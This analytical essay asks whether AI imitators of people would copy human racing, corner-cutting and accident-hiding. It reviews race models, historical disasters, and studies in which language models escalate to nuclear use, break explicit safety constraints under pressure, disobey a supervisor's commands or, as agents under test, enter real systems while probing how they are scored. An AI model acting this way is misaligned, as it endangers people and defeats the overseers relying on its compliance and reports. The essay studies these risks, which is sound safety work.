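Choosing experienced demonstrators would not necessarily solve this. Most of the people in the nine Canadian cases were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. This does not show that experts are more careless, since they may do more of the dangerous work. People also don't always learn from accidents. A researcher at the University of New Mexico had an accident with anthrax in 2003, and the same laboratory had another accident the next year. New safety equipment doesn't always help either. At Texas A&M University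 in 2006, a researcher caught brucellosis while cleaning a supposedly foolproof chamber that a professor had invented for experiments with airborne pathogens.

Keeping quiet about accidents may be the hardest habit to detect in an AI that imitates people. Workers at Boston University caught a dangerous form of tularemia from what they believed was a harmless strain, and the public learned of it largely because the late reporting caused a scandal. An AI trained to imitate a laboratory that hides its accidents would tend to hide its own, and its operators might mistake the lack of reports for a good safety record.

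## Why do people race and cut corners, and would a copy of them do the same?

The scientist in Taiwan who caught SARS was in a hurry to travel, and people at Pirbright knew the pipes were damaged before they leaked. In both cases, people had a safer option and did not take it. Precautions take time and money, and people are more tempted to skip them when a rival might finish first.

### A race between two teams

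In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this temptation. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

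A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team has a reason to cut safety, and so does its rival. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. For *n*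 teams, the stopping point is µ/(*en*) or 1, whichever is lower.

The chance of disaster is now 50%, and neither team has gained anything, because each still wins half the time. Each team's expected payoff is now 0.25, instead of the 0.5 it would have been if both had stayed completely safe.

With µ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
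|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make things worse here because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. Information also adds to the risk, because a team that knows it is weak can see that its only hope of winning is to skip precautions. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its safety level until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake. For example, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 settles at a safety level of 0.1 when enmity is 1.

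The risk also depends on the technology. If skill counts for much more than skipping precautions (µ = 4), two teams with full enmity cause a disaster 8% of the time when each knows only its own capability, and 23% of the time when each also knows the other's.

The most questionable number is the enmity. If the disaster is human extinction, *e* = 1 means that a team would consider its rival's success as bad as everyone dying. Few people would say they feel this way, but they may act as if they do when they don't quite believe in the disaster.

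### How people play such a game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race online in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a large prize, but could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

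The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that a separate test of risk appetite would predict their choices. Neither prediction held up. The best predictor was the rival's last move. If two players were level and one had just played safely, an unsafe move by the other nearly doubled the odds that the first would play unsafely next.

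The effect in the paper's title is less certain. After both players had played safely, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the experiment needs repeating before we rely on them. Still, it's plausible that many people who would not cut corners first will do so once a rival has.

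### Cutting corners while following the rules

Organizations can also take dangerous risks without a rival. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. It broke apart because the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets, failed. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. NASA pressured the company, whose managers overruled the engineers. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

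The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first took the Challenger launch for a case of "amoral, calculating managers" breaking the rules. When she read the records, she found that NASA had followed its decision procedures consistently. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains how the agency came to accept a dangerous fault. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, but the next flight often came back with less damage or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. When the damage was much worse than usual, it seemed to come from rare circumstances that wouldn't recur. Engineers came to see recurring damage as normal wear. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

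Each safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle could fly with this damage. But the shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last flight. At 95% confidence, 24 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as almost 12% per flight.

The schedule made the problem worse. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but did not make time to investigate ambiguous faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Meeting deadlines also helped NASA secure its yearly funding from Congress. Senior officials reviewed every launch, but they relied on the engineers' own analysis and so confirmed the mistake.

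NASA removed managers and rewrote rules after the Challenger accident. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, because insulating foam broke off and damaged it, another problem NASA had tolerated for years. The Challenger investigators had recommended a safety office with direct authority over all safety work. NASA created the office without that authority, and its local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

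An imitator trained on NASA's records would probably have approved the Challenger launch. Removing dishonest or careless people from the training data would not have helped much, because most of the engineers and managers involved were neither. Freezing the imitator's parameters after training would not help either. Its actions depend on everything that has happened so far, and it has learned that people become less cautious after a run of safe flights, so it would become less cautious too.

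### A race against a program that had ended

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969. In April 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. By then the Soviet government had decided to expand its own program, using the new techniques of genetic engineering. The expanded program was by far the largest in the world and ran for about 20 years. It included the anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk.

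In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) tries to explain this decision. The official documents are still secret, so he relies largely on defectors and former weapons scientists, and some of his account is informed guesswork.

Fear of falling behind played a large part. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and this set Soviet biology back by decades. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Soviet leadership, probably feared that the country would never catch up with the West. He apparently persuaded the leaders that the United States was likely to make weapons with genetic engineering. This was also a good way to raise money. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Former weapons scientists said he had no personal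 interest in such weapons.

Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing program, faced other officers who thought biological weapons were useless now that the country had so many nuclear ones. He could answer them by pointing to the supposed American threat.

The Americans destroyed their stocks of biological weapons in front of reporters. They also showed Soviet officials around the former weapons laboratories in August 1972, but the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known better. But military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects.

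The Soviet Union was therefore racing against a program that no longer existed. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, but here accurate information might have weakened the case for racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, that fits this case better. In it, two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace. The models may differ because the older one doesn't include agreements, and rivals who agree to slow down need to see that the other side is slowing down too.

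Even good information might not have been enough, because Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would still have wanted funding. An AI that imitated either man would have learned to describe the threat from a rival in whatever way got a program approved.

### When people held back

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons shows that governments sometimes leave a race. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* places the decision amid growing protests over the American use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. But the United States also saw little military use for biological weapons, so it had little reason to keep them.

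Scientists held back in the 1970s, when they first learned to combine DNA from different organisms. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) traces this restraint to 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that might cause cancer into *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. Another scientist, Bob Pollack, phoned him in alarm. Berg dismissed the concern at first, but he talked it over with friends and dropped the experiment a few months later. In 1974 he and other leading researchers called for a pause on some experiments of this kind. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to proceed, and all but a few agreed that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

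This is probably the best example of restraint in the history of science, but Berg gave up little. He continued with the experiment that interested him more, which moved bacterial genes into the virus and contributed to his Nobel Prize in 1980. The organizers also kept biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. The Soviet Union had already started a program to make weapons with the same techniques.

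The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain showed similarly limited restraint in 1963, when they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where others could detect a test from far away. They kept testing underground, where violations of a ban would have been harder to detect, and went on improving their weapons.

People seem to hold back when they lose little by it and can check on one another. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union broke it. Berg is a partial exception, since he gave up his first experiment before there was an agreement to join. But these are a handful of famous cases, and we rarely hear about dangerous projects that somebody quietly dropped.

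### How an imitator would pick this up

An imitator learns what people do in each kind of situation, including competition. Suppose an engineer skips a safety test 2% of the time in a normal week and 20% of the time when a rival is about to release a product (invented figures). A good imitator learns both rates without needing any desire to win. If its developers test it only under calm conditions, they will measure the 2% rate and may then deploy it in a race, where the rate is 20%.

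Describing a competitive situation to a language model may be enough to make it act as if it were racing. Its training text includes many people urging each other to beat the competition, and a prompt about a rival could lead the model to imitate one of them, much as other contexts evoke other personas.

Imitators may also react to each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach the dangerous equilibrium gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. When people do this over several years, regulators and journalists have some chance of noticing. Two companies run by fast imitators might go through the same steps in days.

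Developers can make corner-cutting more common by choosing which imitators to keep. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) warns that natural selection among AI systems may favor selfish traits. Suppose a company runs imitators of 100 different engineers. Ten of the imitators skip checks, as their engineers do, and so get 1.5 times as much done as the others. Every month, the company replaces its imitators with new copies in proportion to how much work each one did. The hasty ones make up 10% of the workforce at first, 46% after five months and about 86% after ten.

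Each imitator is still an accurate copy of a real engineer, and nobody has used reinforcement learning. But the workforce is now much less careful than the 100 engineers were. Companies promote hasty people too, but they can't replace most of their staff with copies of those people within a year.

### Would any capable agent race?

One objection is that incentives, not imitation, cause people to race and cut corners. The race model contains no assumptions about human psychology beyond the payoffs, so any agent that faced those payoffs and chose well would cut its safety level to 0.5, whether or not it had learned from people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. This can happen if the catastrophe would hit everyone regardless of who caused it and each player expects the other to go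 ahead anyway, because then holding back protects nobody.

The objection is right when racing really does benefit those who race. In those situations, replacing the imitator with another kind of AI would not help, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning might cut corners more thoroughly than people do. The only solution would be to change the incentives, for instance with inspections or penalties.

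However, the payoffs depend partly on what the players want, and an imitator gets its attitudes, including enmity, from its demonstrators. For two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. A copy of someone who hates to lose would therefore race in situations where a copy of a more relaxed person would not.

Researchers also disagree about whether racing benefits the racer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build human-level AI is not in the racer's interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk of disaster rules out racing. If these analyses are right, an agent that judged the situation correctly would slow down when the danger was great. People who kept racing would be making a mistake that an imitator would copy.

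Some evidence suggests that people's choices do not follow the payoffs closely. Fernández Domingos and Han worked out which of four simple strategies would be stable in their game. With a maximum risk of 60%, it was best to start unsafely. With a maximum of 90%, the only stable strategy was to start safely and then copy the rival. Yet people who played at the two risk levels chose the unsafe option about equally often. This may be mostly noise, since the model fitted the data best when its players chose rather randomly. The stakes were also small, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

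People are also sometimes more cautious than the payoffs favor. Berg gave up an experiment that no rule forbade, and a copy of him might have done the same. An AI that imitates people could therefore be safer in a race than one that cares only about winning, provided the people it imitates are like Berg and its developers don't discard the copies that hold back.

To test whether AI systems cut corners because of incentives or because they inherited the tendency from people, researchers could put three kinds of AI into the same race: imitators of typical players, imitators of unusually cautious players, and agents trained only on the game's rewards. They would then change the rewards so that cutting corners no longer benefits a player, but keep all the talk of rivals and falling behind. If incentives explain the behavior, all three should cut corners when it benefits them and stop when it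 doesn't. If the tendency comes from people, the typical imitators should keep cutting corners after the change, and the cautious ones should hold back even when cutting corners would benefit them.

The experiment would also need players with no rival. Fernández Domingos and Han gave everyone a rival, and an unsafe move earned more in every round regardless of who was ahead, so some players may have chosen it for the money rather than to beat their rival. The question is harder to answer for today's language models, because developers train them both on human text and with rewards. A model that cuts corners in a race could have learned to do so from either.

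## Do current AI systems escalate and break safety rules as people do?

Researchers don't yet seem to have run the three-way race described above, but they have put language models in charge of simulated crises and given them chances to break safety rules. Most of these experiments only compare one model with another. To learn whether a model's risk is human-level, we also need to know how people act in the same situation. Only two of the studies below gave people and models the same exercise.

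Many of the experiments are war games, in which players take the part of leaders in a fictional crisis and choose how to respond.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

The best comparison comes from Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia and divided them into 48 teams. (The published abstract of *Human vs. Machine* gives 107 experts. The fuller text mentions "the first 107 human players", so the sample probably grew.)

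Each team advised the US president in a crisis near Taiwan, where an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats. The president put protecting American service members ahead of limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. The team first set the rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to decide what to do next. The game had no nuclear option.

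Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) received the same briefing and simulated whole teams of six, including their discussions, in 80 games per configuration. Lamparth and colleagues then compared how often human and simulated teams chose each of 21 actions. The difference from the experts was not statistically significant on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

This is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds. With only 48 human teams, only fairly large differences would be statistically significant, so some of the "matching" actions may differ too. The more capable models also matched the experts on fewer actions, though we would expect them to match on more if better models were simply better imitators.

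The models were more aggressive than the experts in only some of their choices. All three were more likely than the experts to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Their responses to the misfire were a clearer warning sign. Among teams that had first chosen to de-escalate, 65% of the human teams then took aggressive action, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The models may abandon restraint more easily than people, but the margins of error overlap or touch.

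The researchers also described the simulated players on a team as all strict pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths. Neither description made a statistically significant difference to any model's choices. This is a serious failure for an imitator, because the point of copying a careful person is that she acts differently from a reckless one.

The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, even when told to argue. Yet writing out their discussions made the models' choices more aggressive. Longer discussions brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression and tended to push GPT-4o past it. Lamparth and colleagues chose the discussion length for their main comparison after seeing these results, so how human the models looked depended partly on that choice.

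Even if the models had matched the human teams perfectly, we would learn little about catastrophes. If none of the 48 human teams had chosen some disastrous action, the true rate among such teams could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. The experts also knew they were playing a game. Developers have long since replaced all three models.

### Newer models and business students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with MBA students at American universities. The students had played four simulated crises, over the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group represented a country or organization and, in each round, picked one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options.

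In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about the rate expected from picking at random among three to six options (17% to 33%).

We can't say how far the models fell short without knowing how often two groups of students agree. Each choice was made by one group, and another group might have chosen differently, so even a good imitator would often fail to match those choices, as the chess program Maia often failed to match human moves.

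The severity of the choices is easier to compare. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round, and the students' severity was somewhere in the middle of the models' range. The results suggest that these models escalate about as much as business students overall, but not at the same moments. An official who relied on the overall rate would not know in which crises the model would be harsher than a person.

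Other studies compare models with people in different ways. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a war game from George Mason University, NATO defense attachés faced an AI adversary for five turns. They and a group of Russia experts then judged whether its behavior resembled Russian practice. Such judgments can expose a bad imitation, but a model could seem convincingly Russian and still escalate twice as often as Russian leaders would. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves in a simulated dispute over Greenland with what governments did in superpower territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. The governments' decisions were real rather than made in a game, but they faced different situations from the models, which could explain any gap between them.

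### Nuclear games without human players

The most alarming results come from a study with no human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the choice knew about the replacement.

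In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage in its headline for nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule turned a less extreme nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly it was losing.

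Payne calls this rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. But history is a poor comparison for a game, because people may also use nuclear weapons more freely when nobody can die. One old finding suggests that people would still be more restrained than machines. Lamparth and colleagues cite a history in which J. R. Emery reports that early American attempts to replace human war-game players with computer models led to more nuclear use, though those models had little in common with today's. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) objects that Payne's study offers little insight into nuclear conflicts that humans control.

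A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), found far more restraint. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In half of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis. The model can recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues say they have no human answers to compare these with, and they want future work to collect some.

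*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a scenario at the other extreme, the last round of a board game in which only one side has nuclear weapons. Launching guarantees victory, and the other side can't retaliate. The prompt tells the model that its leaders expect it to win and never mentions civilians.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
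|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single recommendation in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | A game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | A game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | The last round of a board game, in English | 100% of runs |

The rates differ partly because the first row is per decision and Payne's rows are per game. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions would use them in about a third of 20-turn games, so the difference between the first two rows may mean little. But Payne's deadline games lasted only 11 turns on average, and at 2% per turn, nuclear weapons would be used in about 20% of those games, not all of them.

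So something about the deadline games changed what GPT-5.2 chose, probably the deadline itself, which made losing final. Payne can't be sure, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without, and GPT-5.2 played only a few games of each kind.

GPT-5.2 therefore has no single rate of nuclear use to compare with a human rate. People's behavior also depends on the situation, and a person told to win a board game with no possible retaliation might well launch every time. We have to test people in the same situations as GPT-5.2 and compare the rates for each situation separately.

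### How much depends on the wording

Small changes to a scenario can matter as much as the choice of model. Touchent ran each version of his game 30 times with each of nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs when its side was already winning and had no need to launch. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese runs.

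The language of the model's reasoning mattered most. When Touchent added an instruction to the winning side's English prompt to do all the analysis in English, the launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. When he asked for the analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. However, language isn't a reliable safeguard, because five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

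The advice of the models that Jensen and colleagues tested also depended on the country they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in an average of 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They increased the rate of these recommendations by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and made no significant difference for the other five models.

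The models often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. For the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question.

This variation can be consistent with good imitation, because an imitator that samples its answers should vary as much as the people it copies. But an unreliable model's answers would also vary. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how much experts disagree about these scenarios and how often the same expert changes her mind.

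### Breaking rules under pressure

The war games mostly offer choices that a government is allowed to make, so they provide little evidence about whether a model will break an explicit rule. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes one of the exceptions, a 2025 study of 12 models. Some of the models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

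*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested rule-breaking more systematically, with 5,874 tasks in cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation (an AI system spreading or copying itself without permission). In each task, the model has two simulated tools that would achieve the same goal, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warn it not to use the harmful tool and explain what damage that would do. The safe tool then returns only error messages, while the model is under one of six kinds of pressure, such as a time limit, a shortage of resources or the prospect of gaining more autonomy.

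Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% under pressure on the benchmark's measure of how readily a model uses the harmful tool. OpenAI's o3 scored lowest of the models that Sehwag and colleagues highlight, but it also got worse as the pressure rose.

The name of the tool mattered a great deal. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tools had alarming names and 59.3% when they had harmless-sounding ones. For example, a tool for forcing "privilege escalation" to read computer logs became one for enabling "direct log access". Under both names, the tool did the same thing and carried the same warning about its consequences.

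*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (ODCV-Bench, 2025) tests a situation closer to the one in which NASA's managers came to accept damaged seals. An AI agent works through a multi-step task on an isolated computer. It has an ordinary performance target, and nobody asks it to do anything harmful. The benchmark scores how often the agent breaks its constraints to reach the target and how serious the violations are.

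Both benchmarks tested only models. Sehwag and colleagues designed their test with human psychology in mind, citing research in which people generally avoid harmful acts except under acute stress or strong incentives. The models' scores move in the same direction, but we don't know from that research what share of people would use the harmful tool in these tasks, so we can't say whether 79.0% is better or worse than the human rate. Finding out would require giving the same tools, targets and warnings to a group of system administrators or laboratory workers.

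People might behave unexpectedly if tested on PropensityBench. The safe tool never works, so the only way to follow the rules is to leave the task unfinished. Many employees would find that hard with a deadline approaching, as the staff who launched Challenger did, though most would probably phone someone.

### Copying people or chasing reward?

A model that breaks rules under pressure as often as people do may have learned to do so from human text or from its reward training. The case for imitators applies only if it learned this from human text. If it matches people in today's tests because of its reward training, its behavior could diverge from theirs as that training continues.

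The most direct evidence would come from testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a comparison of this kind in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attacks. They ran ten simulations per model for each of three starting scenarios.

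One of the five models was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 with pretraining only. About 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks, or around 20 per simulation. It once justified an attack by noting that many countries have nuclear weapons and adding, "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4, which was also trained on human preferences, launched no nuclear attacks. The other three models had such training too, and at most about 0.2% of their actions were nuclear attacks.

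GPT-4-Base, the purest imitator in the study, was by far the most violent model, and later training seems to have made it much safer. This is some evidence against the hope that a pretrained model will be as careful as the average person. But it doesn't show that people would launch 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than their models were. GPT-4-Base imitates text, and a list of countries named after colors, with scores for military strength, may lead it to write more like gamers on a forum than like foreign ministers. It is also bad at following instructions, and it was given a shortened history of the game, although tests suggested that the shortening made little difference.

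GPT-4's lack of launches is also weak evidence. Its 30 simulations add up to 3,360 turns by individual countries. Even if we treat these turns as independent, the result is compatible with a launch risk of up to about 1 in 1,100 per turn.

The later training in this comparison rewarded answers that people preferred, which are usually polite and harmless. Developers now also reward models for completing tasks, which could easily have the opposite effect. None of the studies above tested the same model before and after training on task completion. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test entered real computer systems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents in the largest incident seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which suggests that their behavior came more from reward training than from copying people.

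Payne thinks preference training may explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained until a deadline made defeat final. The training may have raised the model's threshold for escalation without ruling escalation out. He presents this as a hypothesis because he has no access to the details of OpenAI's training.

The models may escalate because of the text they were trained on. Payne points out that Cold War strategists often wrote about tactical nuclear weapons as if they were usable. Rivera and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that scholars of international relations have written more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate. If the training text is the cause, a model that imitates the strategists' writing could be far more willing to use nuclear weapons than the leaders of the time, none of whom used one against a nuclear-armed rival.

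The language effect also fits with imitation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was winning, its reasoning included moral terms in 80% of the Japanese runs and 43% of the English ones, even though the prompt contained no moral terms. Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims of the atomic bombings, so a model reasoning in Japanese draws on different writers. However, he could not inspect the training data, and developers' safety training may also work differently across languages.

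The results with renamed tools are ambiguous too. Sehwag and colleagues take them as a sign that safety training taught the models to avoid alarming words without teaching them to think about consequences. But people are also more comfortable with "direct log access" than with "privilege escalation", so a model that imitates people well might react to the names similarly.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same tasks to people and to one model at several stages of its training. If the model already breaks rules at the human rate after pretraining, copying is enough to explain it. If the rate climbs only once developers start to reward finished tasks, the rewards are the likelier cause. A purely pretrained model such as GPT-4-Base may follow instructions too poorly to take the test properly, but researchers could first train it on records of people doing similar work.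 Only the developers have the earlier versions of the leading models, so they would have to run the experiment themselves or give outsiders access.

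## Does copying a person also copy the checks that surround people?

A model that broke rules as often as people do could still be more dangerous, because people work inside institutions. Launching a nuclear weapon usually takes more than one person, colleagues can object to a dangerous experiment, and anyone who ignores the rules may lose their job or go to prison. People's safety record results from both their own behavior and these checks, and a model that imitates one person copies only the behavior.

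Some effects of the checks get into the training data. An engineer who repeats a test because she fears an inquiry leaves a record of doing so, and an imitator trained on that record will repeat the test too. In familiar situations, an imitator can therefore keep habits that people learned from fear, even though nobody can punish the imitator.

But people also rely on checks. Suppose the engineer approves doubtful designs because she knows a reviewer will look at them next, which may be sensible in her office. An AI that imitates her perfectly will approve doubtful designs too, and if the company has removed the reviewer to save time, nobody will catch the bad ones.

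Delay is a check that is especially easy to lose by accident. A committee that meets once a month gives everyone four weeks to change their minds, even if nobody chose the schedule for that reason. If AI imitators settle the matter in an afternoon, people lose that time to reconsider.

### Is one person safer than an institution?

This depends on whether a single failure can cause the catastrophe or several people have to fail together.

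One careless laboratory worker may be enough to release a pathogen. If each of 50 workers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a year (an invented figure), the laboratory's risk is about 1 in 200 per year. An imitator that does one worker's job would then have about one-fiftieth of the laboratory's risk.

Institutions can also overrule people who are right. Managers overruled the engineers who advised against launching Challenger. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov reported a missile warning as a false alarm although his computer had given it the highest reliability rating. The best argument for copying individuals is that we could copy people like these without the superiors and colleagues who might talk them out of their doubts. However, Petrov could not launch anything himself, so his report to his superiors is weak evidence of what he would have done if the final decision had been his.

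When several people have to agree on a decision, a reckless person can have a safe record. Captain Savitsky called for his nuclear torpedo in 1962, and Vasily Arkhipov calmed him down. Zbigniew Brzezinski was about to recommend retaliation when a colleague phoned to say that the alarm was false. Neither case ended in a launch, so a list of launches doesn't show the difference between these men and the colleagues who stopped or corrected them. An AI that imitated Savitsky and had sole authority over the torpedo could be far more dangerous than the submarine's record suggests.

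I think the argument against copying individuals is stronger when an act normally needs several people's agreement, because those are the cases where we can learn least about any one of them from the record.

### How small risks add up

Institutions also limit how many decisions people make. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the same formula as before gives a risk of about 0.1% per year at 1,000 decisions a year and about 63% at a million.

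To bring the 63% back to 0.1%, the risk per decision would have to fall to one in a billion, or a new check would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 catastrophic errors.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If one imitator makes all the decisions, many of its errors may happen at the same time, because it misjudges the same kind of situation every time. In the extreme case, all million decisions are right or wrong together. The chance of any catastrophe is then only one in a million per year, but in a year when one happens, every decision is wrong.

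Correlated errors can make it less likely that anything goes wrong, while making the damage worse when something does. They have no such advantage for checks, because a check is only useful if it works when the first decision-maker has failed.

### Asking a copy for a second opinion

If two people must both approve a launch, and each wrongly approves one false alarm in 100, they will both approve one false alarm in 10,000, provided their errors are independent. If they are replaced by two identical copies that receive the same information and always give the same answer, both copies will approve one false alarm in 100, so the second copy adds no protection.

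If an imitator chooses at random, a second copy may catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose the imitator has a 1% chance of approving each false alarm. Two copies that draw separately will then both approve a false alarm only one time in 10,000. But if the imitator always approves one particular kind of false alarm, which makes up 1% of the total, the second copy will approve those too.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes making AI systems reliable by having them vote, assumes that errors are random. It treats runs of the same model as independent if they use different random seeds, so if each run fails with probability *p*, two runs both fail with probability *p*². That may be reasonable for random slips in small, simple steps.

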